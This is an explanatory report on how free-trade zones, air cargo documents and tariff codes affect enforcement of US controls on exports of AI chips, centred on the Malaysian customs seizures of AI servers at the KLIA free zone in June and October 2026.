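# Free-trade zones, AI chip diversion and the customs gaps in export enforcement

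## Free-trade zones, controlled AI hardware and why goods wait in zones

A free-trade zone, or free zone, is a fenced area, usually at a seaport or airport, where traders can land, store and repack goods, then send them abroad, without paying the host country's import duties. There are thousands of these zones, and most of the cargo in them is ordinary. Some of it, though, is servers built around the processors that developers use to train and run the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the United States has restricted exports of those processors since October 2022. A server can land in a zone, wait there and fly on to a country where it may not lawfully be sent, without formally entering the host country. This is one form of diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user, use or country that the export authorisation or the law does not allow. In 2026, Malaysian customs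 officers seized two such consignments in the free zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport (KLIA).

### Free zones, bonded warehouses and free ports

*Transparency in the Backbone of Global Supply Chains*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines a free zone by three features: it has a boundary and lies outside the normal customs area; a public, private or mixed authority manages it; and firms that locate there get special benefits. The main benefit is that a firm pays tax only when its goods leave the zone for the ordinary customs area. The Revised Kyoto Convention, a treaty on customs procedure, treats goods in a free zone as outside the customs territory "insofar as import duties and taxes are concerned". A free zone is still national soil, and nothing in that definition puts it beyond the reach of the police, criminal law or export control.

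The United States passed its Foreign-Trade Zones Act in 1934, and Europe's first modern zone opened beside Shannon airport in Ireland in 1959. The usual estimate today is 3,500 to 4,000 zones worldwide, but the RUSI commentary notes that there is no proper count and no international agreement on basic rules.

The rules on what a trader may do inside a zone therefore vary by country. Malaysia has industrial zones for manufacturing and free commercial zones for trading, storage and repacking. The Royal Malaysian Customs Department's *Guide on Free Commercial Zone* (2016) lists the approved activities in a commercial zone as trading (retail only in a few named zones), break-bulking (splitting a large consignment into smaller ones), grading, relabelling, repacking and other work that adds value. Twenty crated servers from one factory might leave the zone as four lots of five, repacked and relabelled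 for four different buyers, and none of those steps would be irregular in itself.

The tax privilege applies to goods for trade. If a company brings in racks, office furniture or a forklift for its own use inside the zone, under the guide it must file an import declaration and pay any duty. Presumably the same rule would apply to a server that a warehouse operator switched on to run its own stock system.

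A bonded warehouse gives a similar benefit on a different legal basis. It is inside the ordinary customs territory, and the customs authority suspends the tax for as long as the goods stay in the licensed building. In the Malaysian guide, tax on goods in a bonded warehouse is "suspended", while no tax is due on goods that arrive in a free commercial zone for trade. (The guide refers to a goods and services tax that Malaysia replaced in 2018.) Customs officers therefore have a pending claim on warehoused goods and a reason to keep count of them, but they have no claim on goods in a zone until somebody moves them into the principal customs area, the part of Malaysia where ordinary duties apply.

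The whole of Hong Kong is a free port. Goods enter free of duty, apart from a few products such as spirits and tobacco, and there is no internal customs boundary to cross. A buyer can run a server in the city the day it arrives, whereas in a free zone the buyer would first have to import it.

### Lawful reasons for staging servers

Staging means holding goods at an intermediate point before sending them on. It is lawful and common, and owners of AI servers have more reasons to do it than owners of most other cargo.

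The most obvious reason to keep goods in a zone is tax. Many countries charge no tariff on computers, under a World Trade Organization agreement on information technology, so the saving on servers is mainly in value added tax or sales tax. A 10% import tax on a $30 million consignment ties up $3 million from the day of entry, even if the importer can later claim it back. An owner who keeps the servers in a zone until a customer is ready pays no import tax in the meantime, and never owes it to the host country if the servers go to a customer abroad.

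Goods also wait in zones to be consolidated. A computing cluster needs network switches, cabling and cooling equipment as well as servers, often from different factories, and a buyer may want all of it to arrive together. The Royal Malaysian Customs Department describes a standard arrangement in which a Malaysian supplier sells to an overseas buyer, who asks for delivery to a third party in the zone. The third party, which can be any agent the buyer appoints, combines or works on the goods before exporting them. It is therefore normal for the firm holding the goods to be neither their seller nor their final user, and an investigator can infer little from that alone.

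Zones also suit regional distributors, which keep stock near several markets and ship as orders come in. Malaysia is a natural place for this. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres at nearly US$100 billion since 2021. Building on that scale causes delays. Servers may be ready before their hall has power or cooling, and they are better kept in a guarded airport warehouse than on a construction site.

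Since November 2026, legal uncertainty has been a further reason for goods to wait, because a shipment already in transit when the rules change has to be held somewhere. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was reportedly holding back server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it and its partners worked out how to comply with new US rules, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

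None of this helps an officer tell whether crated servers are waiting for a data hall or a false buyer, because they look the same while they are in storage.

### Which AI hardware the United States controls

The first controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), revised them a year later. BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Two further rules, from January and November 2026, have changed the controls enough that older accounts are no longer reliable.

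BIS defines controlled chips by performance, regardless of brand. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work at different levels of precision on one scale. Chips above the thresholds fall under control code 3A090, and computers that contain them, including servers, fall under 4A090.

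The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, sets out most of the current position on destinations. A seller now has to check several things, any of which can make a licence necessary:

- **The country.** A licence is necessary for China, for Macau and for other countries that BIS groups together for reasons of national security, missile technology or an arms embargo. Hong Kong counts as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains.
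- **Five countries with a high risk of diversion.** These are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, provided that the seller reports the transaction.
- **The buyer's parent company.** A firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country needs a licensed supplier wherever the firm itself is. BIS restated this in guidance of May 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, another law firm's note, gives Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as examples of places where a local address makes no difference.
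- **The data centre's customers.** A licence is necessary if the seller knows that the chips are for a data centre that will give companies from those same countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. At 21,000 TPP a chip, that is about 570 chips.

For most other countries, the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement for sales. In the same rule, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but that was never enforced.

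Until 19 November 2026, a Malaysian firm with no parent in China or another embargoed country could generally buy these servers without a US licence. A consignment could therefore reach KLIA lawfully, and any offence might begin only when it was flown onward.

The United States may now approve sales of some advanced chips to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective from 15 January 2026, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS used to review applications for such chips under a presumption of denial, but now decides them case by case, with heavy conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received, an independent American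 laboratory has to test samples from each shipment on US soil, and the Chinese recipient has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

This opening applies only to exports from the United States. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for the same chips shipped from any third country. An H200 server in a Malaysian free zone therefore had almost no chance of getting a licence for China, while an identical server in California might get one.

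Very few chips seem to have moved through the new channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports on licensing records that a House of Representatives committee released in November. The records list approvals from December 2025 through May 2026 and mark them "Approved, not shipped". They don't show what happened after May, but Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, found that the licensed chips were still not moving in September. Legal supply to China was authorized through most of 2026, but there is no sign that it had begun to displace smuggling.

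### Export, re-export, transit and transhipment

Suppose a server is shipped from California to a warehouse at KLIA and, three weeks later, to a buyer in Jakarta. The first leg is an export from the United States to Malaysia. If the owner chose the Jakarta buyer only after the server had arrived, the second leg is a re-export, meaning a shipment from a second country to a third of an item subject to the first country's export controls.

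Now suppose the server was bound for Jakarta from the start. If it stays on board while the aircraft stops at Kuala Lumpur, it is in transit through Malaysia. If handlers move it to another aircraft there, that is transhipment. US law treats either journey as an export to Indonesia, because Indonesia is the intended destination. Other countries distinguish transit from transhipment in different ways, and the distinction can determine whether a consignment needs a local permit.

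The crates may follow the same path in all these cases. The cases differ in what the parties intended at departure and what they wrote on the documents, and of these, a customs officer at the midpoint can see only the documents.

Many AI servers never pass through California. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, and assemblers there and elsewhere in Asia build them into servers. American controls still apply through the foreign direct product rule, which covers items made abroad if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced chips in November 2026. Flying a server from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur therefore counts as a re-export under US rules, even though the server has never been in the United States. Courts decide who is liable when such a shipment is diverted, and several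 cases have tested the question. US customs officers have no chance to inspect goods that never leave an American port, so the first officials able to inspect them work for governments that did not write the rule.

### Controls designed around duty

Those officials work within a system that governments built to protect revenue. Customs control in a Malaysian free zone is minimal and "basically only at the exit point", in the words of the Royal Malaysian Customs Department. No tax is due on goods that stay in the zone or are flown back out of the country. Revenue is at risk only when goods enter the rest of Malaysia, so for tax purposes it makes sense to post officers at that exit.

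Export control depends on who will finally use the goods. A server that leaves the zone for a nearby data centre, with tax paid, is the easier case because officials can at least visit it. A server flown abroad is more troubling, and the treasury has no tax to collect on it. Under the 2016 guide, a trader must keep the zone's export declaration as proof that the goods went abroad, because their departure justifies the zero rate of tax. The declaration can fully satisfy a tax auditor without showing whether the named recipient ever took delivery, or passed the goods on a week later.

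The guide is a ten-year-old tax document, so it would naturally focus on tax. Malaysia also has a separate law on strategic goods, and the 2026 seizures show that officers do stop cargo inside a zone. But the gap extends beyond Malaysia. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the American chip controls depend on verifying the end user after sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. In effect, BIS relied on others to identify the final users its rules cover.

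CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 1 December 2026 that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records on chip customers in the country. The government was seeking the importers' names from the United States. If officials cannot readily identify the buyers of servers that enter Malaysia for use there, they are unlikely to know much about the buyers of servers that never formally enter the country.

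### The free commercial zone at KLIA

Malaysia Airports operates KLIA, the country's main international airport, at Sepang, south of the capital. The airport's free zone is a commercial one. Its legal basis is the Free Zones Act 1990, under which the Minister of Finance designates each zone and appoints a free zone authority to administer, maintain and operate it.

Most firms in and around an airport zone like this are intermediaries: cargo handlers, warehouse keepers, traders, and freight forwarders, who arrange transport and paperwork for the owners of goods. At KLIA the handlers include MASkargo, the freight arm of Malaysia Airlines. Traders may also sell goods to one another without moving them. In one worked example in the customs guide, a company in the KLIA zone sells goods to another trader in the same zone, a sale on which the government waived the tax.

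The zone authority and the customs department share supervision of this traffic. The zone authority approves certain movements and oversees the disposal of goods within the zone. Customs controls the exit into the principal customs area and can audit the books of any company in the zone, which must keep its records for seven years. In the guide's example, a consignment flown from KLIA to the free zone at Penang's airport needs the zone authority's approval on a free zone form. If the consignment goes by road, it crosses the principal customs area and needs approval from customs.

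## The 2026 seizures at Kuala Lumpur International Airport

Customs officers can also inspect cargo while it is still inside the zone, and they do so for all kinds of goods. In August 2025 they searched a warehouse in the KLIA zone and found 464,000 contraband cigarettes declared as "courier bags", according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes illicit ciggies, drugs and e-bikes in multiple cases* (2025). In 2026 they twice found servers containing advanced AI chips.

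Nearly everything public about those two seizures comes from two press conferences by the airport's customs directors. Reuters, the Associated Press and the Malaysian newspapers reported the same briefings, so agreement among their stories confirms little beyond what officials said.

### 72 servers in June

At about 4.30pm on 5 June 2026, customs officers seized 72 servers that had arrived in the zone by air. Zulkifli Muhammad, then the KLIA customs director, announced the seizure on 26 June, and officers showed reporters a pallet of the machines. Customs valued the servers at RM52.92 million (about US$12.9 million), "inclusive of duties and taxes", according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil*.

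Zulkifli said the servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another, without the permit that Malaysian law requires. The paperwork listed the goods as "computer components", which he called an attempt to avoid detection. It also listed Malaysia as a transit destination, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

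One person was in detention by the time of the announcement. The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026) calls this person a suspect, while the paper's other report of the same briefing says an individual was detained "to assist in the probe". Customs also called in a Malaysian company that had helped arrange the shipment. BusinessToday's *Malaysian Customs Foil Attempts To Smuggle Advance Chip Worth US$13 Million* (2026) describes the company as a local logistics firm. The request for help is not an accusation, and logistics firms routinely book flights for goods they have never seen, using the client's description.

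The investigation is under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a catch-all control that requires 30 days' notice before certain unlisted goods move through the country.

### 30 servers in October

Officers made the second find at about 11.30am on 15 October, when they inspected a warehouse in the zone. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), citing the Malaysian news agency Bernama, reports that they found 30 servers that had arrived under a single air waybill, the transport document for air cargo. Aspalila Ag Tuah, by then the airport's customs director, announced the seizure on 28 October and valued the servers at about RM49.5 million (roughly US$12.1 million).

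Her account was close to the one her predecessor gave in June. The servers had come from an Asian country, the syndicate meant to re-export them to another, and nobody had obtained the permit. The servers were declared as "electronic components" according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), and as "electric components" according to the Associated Press report, which Fortune published as *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The difference probably comes from translation.

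Customs also called in a Malaysian firm that had facilitated this shipment. Officials did not name the firm in either case, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was the same one. Popular AI reports that no one had been arrested over the October consignment by the time of the briefing.

### Why route servers through Malaysia

At both briefings, officials gave the same motive for the stop at KLIA. In October, they said the syndicate used Malaysia "to ensure there would be no restrictions imposed" on the way to the next destination. They did not say whose restrictions. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) interprets these as the restrictions that would have applied on a direct route. This is plausible, since officials in the first country might look harder at a server addressed to a restricted destination than at one addressed to Kuala Lumpur.

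But Malaysia has had its own restrictions since July 2025, when the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) made all three kinds of movement subject to a permit with immediate effect. Sending servers through KLIA after that date therefore added a legal requirement. The detour would make sense only if the sender expected Malaysian officers not to notice what was in the crates, or did not know about the rule. An expectation that officers would not notice fits the allegation of a false description. Ignorance of the rule is harder to believe for October, after the international press had reported the June seizure.

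If the documents did list Malaysia as a transit point, they presumably also named a further stop. In that case, customs has known the declared destination of the June servers from the start and has chosen not to disclose it. That destination may not be the real one, since goods shipped through one intermediate country can be shipped through another.

### The alleged syndicate

Aspalila said in October that customs suspected the network behind the June shipment. She said there were at least five linked cases, worth more than RM100 million in total. The reports differ slightly on what she was counting. AsiaOne reports at least five cases involving chip seizures, Fortune reports five attempted smuggling operations including the one in June, and Popular AI describes the October seizure as the fifth case of 2026.

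The two known seizures total RM102.4 million, which accounts for the whole published figure of "more than RM100 million" and leaves almost nothing for the other cases, of which there are at least three. The published figure is only a minimum, but an official with RM150 million of seized hardware to report would probably have said so. The other cases may have been small, or they may have been attempts in which officers seized little or nothing, which would fit the Associated Press wording. Customs has given no dates, places or quantities for them. There is therefore no good basis for assuming five cases of about RM50 million each and concluding that the syndicate moved RM250 million of servers through Malaysia.

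Customs has not published its evidence for the link either. The publicly known similarities between the two consignments are the airport, a route between two unnamed Asian countries and a vague description as components. Much lawful electronics freight has all of these features, so they would be weak grounds for linking the cases. Investigators may well have stronger evidence, such as a shared company, address or payment.

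If they are right that one network sent both consignments, it lost servers worth RM53 million in June and sent another valuable consignment through the same zone 19 weeks later. The first seizure would not have been enough to make it change airports, perhaps because the profit on the consignments that got through covered the loss. If they are wrong, at least two unconnected groups tried the same route within five months, which would suggest that the method is more widely known. Neither case suggests that seizures are a strong deterrent, but the two call for different responses, since a few arrests could be enough to stop a single network.

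### Value per server

The October consignment had 58% fewer servers than the June one but was worth only about 6% less. Dividing the customs values by the number of servers gives the following figures. The last two rows are hypothetical, because nobody has said how many AI chips each server held. They divide the whole value of a server by four and by eight, two common numbers of chips per server.

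| | 5 June | 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Customs value | RM52.92 million | RM49.5 million |
| Duties and taxes included? | Yes | Not stated |
| Value per server | RM0.74 million | RM1.65 million |
| Value per server in US dollars | about $180,000 | about $400,000 |
| Value per chip, if four in each server | RM0.18 million | RM0.41 million |
| Value per chip, if eight in each server | RM0.09 million | RM0.21 million |

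The dollar figure for June uses the conversion in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the Reuters report.

Both values are far above the price of an ordinary office server, which is consistent with the machines being built for AI. But the values don't independently confirm this, because customs must have decided what the machines were before valuing them.

An October server was worth about 2.2 times as much as a June one, and tax cannot explain the gap. The June figure includes duties and taxes, presumably those due if the goods had entered the rest of Malaysia. If the October figure also includes them, the comparison is fair; if it doesn't, the true gap is wider. In the second case, if tax had added 10% to the June value, each June server would have been worth about RM0.67 million before tax, and the ratio would rise to about 2.5.

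The October servers may have been valued higher because they held a newer and more powerful chip, but a larger number of chips could account for most of the difference. If the June machines had four chips each and the October machines had eight of the same model, the values per chip would be RM0.18 million and RM0.21 million, and market prices or memory could explain the remaining gap. Customs may also have used different valuation methods, such as an invoice in one case and a market estimate in the other. An invoice is poor evidence of price in a smuggling case, since someone accused of lying about the goods may also have lied about their value.

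The figures suggest that the two consignments contained different machines, unless customs valued them on very different bases. The figures are not enough to identify the chip, its maker or its generation. The number of chips is also uncertain, because 102 servers would hold 408 chips at four each and 816 at eight.

### What customs has not disclosed

Officials have not named the chips or their manufacturer in either case, and the phrase "advanced AI chips" does little to identify them. Malaysia's control categories use technical thresholds, including total processing performance, which the United States also uses. Popular AI points out that outsiders cannot check whether the seized servers meet these thresholds without knowing the model. The 2025 permit rule applies to chips of US origin, so customs presumably believes that these were American designs. However, Zulkifli declined to say where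 the June chips were made, and section 12 can cover other unlisted goods.

The origin and destination countries are also missing. The origin was given only as "an Asian country", which narrows it down very little because most AI servers come from Asian factories. The destination matters more, and neither customs director named China, though there are reasons to suspect it. China is the main target of the American controls, Malaysia introduced its permit rule under American pressure to stop chips reaching China, and US prosecutors have already alleged shipments to China through Malaysian freight companies. Reporters added all of this as background. The Straits Times notes that Malaysia investigated a similar suspicion in 2025, after reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in the country, and found no evidence of illicit trade.

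The servers' destination would also affect which laws were broken. The onward flight might have broken only Malaysian law if the buyer needed no American licence, but it would almost certainly have broken American law as well if the servers were going to China.

Officials have not identified the buyer, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the servers were meant for a data centre, a reseller or a state body, or whether the consignee on the documents was a real company.

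Officials have not said why officers inspected the shipments. The officers may have had a tip from a competitor, an airline or a foreign government, noticed a pattern in the cargo data, or been making a routine check. They do search the zone for ordinary contraband, such as the cigarettes found in August 2025. On 10 June, five days after the first server seizure, they opened six boxes there and found 4,760 vape cartridges, believed to contain methamphetamine, inside computer casings. They could have found the June servers in a similar search. A lead from the first case seems more likely for the October seizure, because customs had been investigating for four months by then.

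Any estimate of how much gets through depends on how officers chose which consignments to open, and the public record is consistent with both random checks and precise information. If officers picked consignments at random and opened one in fifty, the two finds would suggest roughly a hundred similar consignments over the same period. If they acted on precise information both times, the two finds might be nearly all there was.

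Few facts can therefore be treated as established. Customs holds 102 servers, which it took from the KLIA free zone on two known dates. The claim that permits were missing is probably reliable too, because the government can check its own files. The intent to deceive, the planned onward flights and the existence of a single syndicate are allegations that no court has tested. Prosecutors might not need to prove all of them. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, a note by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, explains that even an unintentional breach of section 12 is an offence, though with lower maximum penalties.

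As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public charges or court filings over either consignment, and no reports of a further seizure of AI servers at the airport. What happened to the person detained in June is also unknown.

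## What customs officers see in waybills, manifests and tariff codes

Customs officers cannot open every crate that lands at KLIA, so they usually use the paperwork to decide which ones to inspect. *Moving Air Cargo Globally* (2023), a guide that ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, published with the World Customs Organization (WCO), lists 14 main documents that an air shipment may need. Many of them pass only between private firms, and those that customs receives at a stopover are among the least detailed.

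### One lawful consignment

Suppose a server maker near Taipei sells 30 AI servers to a data-centre company in Mumbai. The buyer has also ordered ten crates of network switches from another supplier. It asks a freight forwarder in the KLIA free zone to hold the servers until the switches arrive, then send everything on together. Everyone involved is honest and holds the necessary licences and permits. Each server costs $400,000, about the customs value of those seized in October, and weighs 150 kg in its crate. In total, the 30 crates weigh 4,500 kg and the servers cost $12 million.

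A second forwarder, in Taipei, arranges the first flight. It also has 60 boxes of car parts, each weighing 10 kg, to send to Kuala Lumpur for another customer, so it books both lots with the airline as one load of 90 pieces weighing 5,100 kg. The table follows the servers from there. The order of the documents comes mainly from the ICAO guide; the firms and figures are fictional.

| Stage | Document | Who sends it to whom | What it reveals |
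|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Invoice and packing list | Server maker to Taipei forwarder | Model, price, Mumbai buyer, contents of each crate |
| Export from Taiwan | Export goods declaration | Taipei forwarder to Taiwanese customs | Goods, value, tariff code, declared destination |
| Booking | House air waybill | Taipei forwarder to server maker | 30 crates, with the server maker as shipper and the zone forwarder as consignee |
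| Booking | Master air waybill | Taipei forwarder to airline | 90 pieces, 5,100 kg, with a forwarder at each end |
| Booking | House manifest | Taipei forwarder to airline | The two separate consignments within the load |
| Take-off | Export cargo declaration and flight manifest | Airline to Taiwanese customs (declaration) and to its staff or agent at KLIA (manifest) | Master waybill number, pieces, weight, short description |
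| Landing at KLIA | Inward manifest | Airline or its agent to Malaysian customs | The same details as the flight manifest |
| Storage | Receiving report and stock record | Zone forwarder, for its own files | Crates received, and perhaps serial numbers |
| Leaving the zone | Export declaration and a new air waybill | Zone forwarder to Malaysian customs (declaration) and to the second airline (waybill) | 40 crates, 5,300 kg, the next consignee |
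| Arrival in Mumbai | Import goods declaration, with the invoice if customs asks | Mumbai forwarder to Indian customs | Buyer, goods, value, tariff code |

The zone forwarder knows a good deal about the servers before they land. ICAO describes a "pre-alert", in which the forwarder at the origin sends its counterpart the invoice, packing list and waybills in advance so the counterpart can prepare for customs clearance. Under Malaysia's *Customs Act 1967*, the pilot or agent of an arriving aircraft must present an inward manifest to customs, but customs doesn't automatically receive the pre-alert documents.

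According to the ICAO guide, customs officers who have reason to suspect a consignment can demand further information, scan the goods or open them. But officers may have to ask for the invoice and packing list, which are the documents most likely to give them a reason for suspicion.

### Why a manifest may name a forwarder and not the buyer

An air waybill is both a contract of carriage and a receipt for the goods. A forwarder acting for the shipper usually sends it to the airline, as the reference page *Air Waybill (AW)* explains. When the forwarder combines goods from several customers, it gives each customer a house air waybill for that customer's goods and makes one contract with the airline, the master air waybill, for the whole load.

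The airline's manifest follows the second layer. For each load on the flight, it lists a waybill or master waybill number, the number of pieces, the weight and the nature of the goods. The description of a mixed load may be only "consolidated cargo". If customs also requires a consignee's name, the airline can copy it from the master waybill, which names the forwarder at the destination as the recipient. The airline isn't concealing anyone by doing this, because its customer is a forwarder.

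Consolidation also obscures how heavy the server crates are. Each weighs 150 kg, but the 90 pieces on the master waybill average 57 kg, which is consistent with many kinds of ordinary freight.

An officer who has the house manifest can see the servers listed separately from the car parts. The *e-AWB Implementation Playbook* from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists separate electronic messages for the waybill, the house waybill, the house manifest and the flight manifest. A customs system that takes in only the flight manifest will therefore lack the house-level detail.

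Even the house waybill doesn't name the Mumbai company in this example. The buyer asked for delivery to the zone, so the consignee for the first flight is the zone forwarder. Staging the goods in the zone hides the buyer on the house waybill, just as consolidation does on the master waybill. An officer who obtains the house documents still needs the invoice or the forwarder's instructions to identify the buyer.

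Master waybills are also easier for an investigator to trace than house waybills. A master number has eleven digits, the first three of which identify the airline, and anyone who has the number can check where the load is. House numbers have no standard format and can be traced only through the forwarder that issued them. If that forwarder is abroad and doesn't answer, the investigator may be unable to trace the shipment any further. Malaysian customs has not said whether the single air waybill in the October seizure was a master or a house waybill, or whether other goods were on it.

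### Where the record breaks

The Taipei waybill covers carriage to Kuala Lumpur, and the contract ends when the zone forwarder collects the crates. Three weeks later the switches arrive, and the forwarder books a flight to Mumbai under a new waybill. Malaysian customs has one entry for 90 pieces weighing 5,100 kg arriving and another for 40 pieces weighing 5,300 kg leaving. Both entries are accurate, but neither refers to the other, and a computer search for matching waybill numbers, weights or piece counts would not connect them.

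This break comes from staging, not from the stop. If the servers had only changed aircraft at KLIA, one waybill could have covered the journey from Taipei to Mumbai, with the same number on both flights. An owner who sends goods to a zone before choosing a customer can't use a through waybill, because there is no final airport to put on it.

The zone forwarder's stock records link the two entries and should show that 30 of the 40 outgoing crates came from Taipei. But customs would normally audit those records after the aircraft had left, and the audit would rely on books kept by one of the firms under examination.

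Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considered a more thorough version of this check, in which auditors would trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final data centre through contracts, invoices, waybills, transport logs and receiving records. They rated its effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. On its own, they expect it to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. They add that tracing every chip this way would not be feasible, because distributors sell through a large and scattered network of resellers.

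Customs officers could also reconnect the record by comparing what the exporter declared in Taiwan with what the importer declared in India. The ICAO guide says that customs administrations at departure and destination "should agree" to exchange data electronically, especially inspection results and arrival notices for high-risk consignments, and that those along the route "may" have routine exchanges. The guide encourages these exchanges but does not require them, and comparisons of export and import declarations seem to be rare for several reasons.

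First, the two administrations may not know they are handling the same goods. If the Taiwanese declaration gave Malaysia as the destination, officials in Taipei would have no reason to contact India. The Indian entry would refer to a flight from Kuala Lumpur and to 40 crates, not 30. To match the two records, officials would have to go through Malaysia, but the servers never formally entered that country, and the information linking the shipments is in a private firm's files.

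Customs administrations also gain little revenue from the work. Taiwan has no import tax to collect on goods that have left, and India can assess the servers from the invoice without Taiwanese help. Customs declarations also contain confidential prices and customers' names that officials can't freely pass on.

The United States cannot fill the gap for this consignment because the servers were never in the country. Exporters must file shipment details electronically in the US Automated Export System, which BIS and US customs can both search, as Avellar and Grunewald note, but those filings cover only goods that leave the United States.

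### What a tariff code can tell an officer

A tariff code looks like a better way to find AI servers, because a computer can search for a number in any language. Nearly all countries base their codes on the Harmonized System (HS), which the WCO maintains. The first six digits are international and each country may add more, so the last four digits of an American code may differ from other countries' digits, according to USPS's *Harmonized System Codes and Other Classification Codes*.

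AI hardware can fall under several tariff codes, depending on its form when it crosses the border. Complete servers usually go under 8471.50, which covers the processing units of computers. Subheading 8471.80 covers other computer units, 8473.30 covers parts and accessories, and 8542.31 covers processors shipped as bare chips. The same processor can therefore fall under three or four codes on its way from the chip factory to the data centre.

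A recent American ruling shows how broad these categories are. In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 18 trays with four AI processors each, under 8471.50.0150, which has a general duty rate of zero. It agreed that a single tray also belongs under 8471.50. An ordinary database server goes under the same ten digits as the rack, so an entry for "one unit" under 8471.50 could cover 72 AI processors, four or none.

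The tariff groups these machines together because it classifies goods by product type, whereas export controls classify them by capability, using measures such as total processing performance (TPP). A server whose AI processors were replaced with much slower ones would keep its tariff code but might no longer need a licence.

Ong (2026), in *Mandatory synchronization of export-control and tariff classifications under STS Circular No. 2/2024*, describes the relationship between tariff codes and export-control categories in Malaysia as many-to-many. Tariff code 8542.31.00, for processors, covers some chips that are on Malaysia's strategic goods list and some that are not. The list's electronics category, in turn, includes processors under one tariff code and signal analysers under another. Ong finds the same problem with some chemicals, which have the same tariff code at any concentration but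 are subject to export controls only from a set concentration.

Malaysia has tried to link the two systems. A 2024 circular requires anyone applying for a permit under the Strategic Trade Act to declare both the strategic category and the tariff code, and to be able to explain why they describe the same product. The European Union publishes tables that match control entries to tariff codes, but these are only advisory, and Ong says the United States and Japan keep the two systems separate. The Malaysian rule should help officers check a permit against a shipment. Ong acknowledges that it can't help when a sender never applies for a permit, and customs says nobody had obtained one for the servers seized at KLIA.

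Officers can still use tariff codes to narrow a search. The WCO's enforcement guide on strategic goods has an annex that profiles many of them by HS chapter, and the WCO's *The updated 2023 version of the STCE Implementation Guide is available* (2024) reports that the annex now follows the 2022 edition of the HS. An officer can learn from a reference like this that goods under a given code might be controlled, but needs the model number and technical specifications to find out whether they are.

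The number of lawful shipments limits even this use. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, or about $790 million a day. The two KLIA consignments were together worth about $25 million, or roughly 45 minutes of that trade. Malaysia's own traffic is smaller, but an alert on every server would still flag mostly lawful goods.

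### The 2028 edition and the American exception

The next edition of the Harmonized System takes effect on 1 January 2028. It has 428 new subheadings, but the summary in the WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* mentions none for servers or AI chips. The main changes concern vaccines, medical equipment, dietary supplements and plastic waste.

A product can get its own subheading on trade volume alone. WCO's *Correlation Tables HS 2022* gives the example of electric toothbrushes, which get one in 2028 because trade in them has grown. AI servers would easily qualify, but they would be harder to define because a performance threshold that made sense when negotiations began could be out of date by the time the code took effect. The latest review took six years, followed by more than two years of preparation. The WCO also refines codes to help enforce international conventions, such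 as the one on hazardous waste, but no convention covers AI chips. If the usual five-year cycle resumes, the next opportunity to add a code will come in about 2033.

National tariffs can change faster, and the United States has already separated some AI hardware. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* explains a 25% duty that took effect on 15 January 2026. It applies to goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 if they contain a chip within either of two ranges:

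- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second;
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

Importers report these goods under an additional code, 9903.79.01. The law firm White & Case says in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the parameters come from US export control rules. The code therefore sorts computers by performance, which the Harmonized System does not do.

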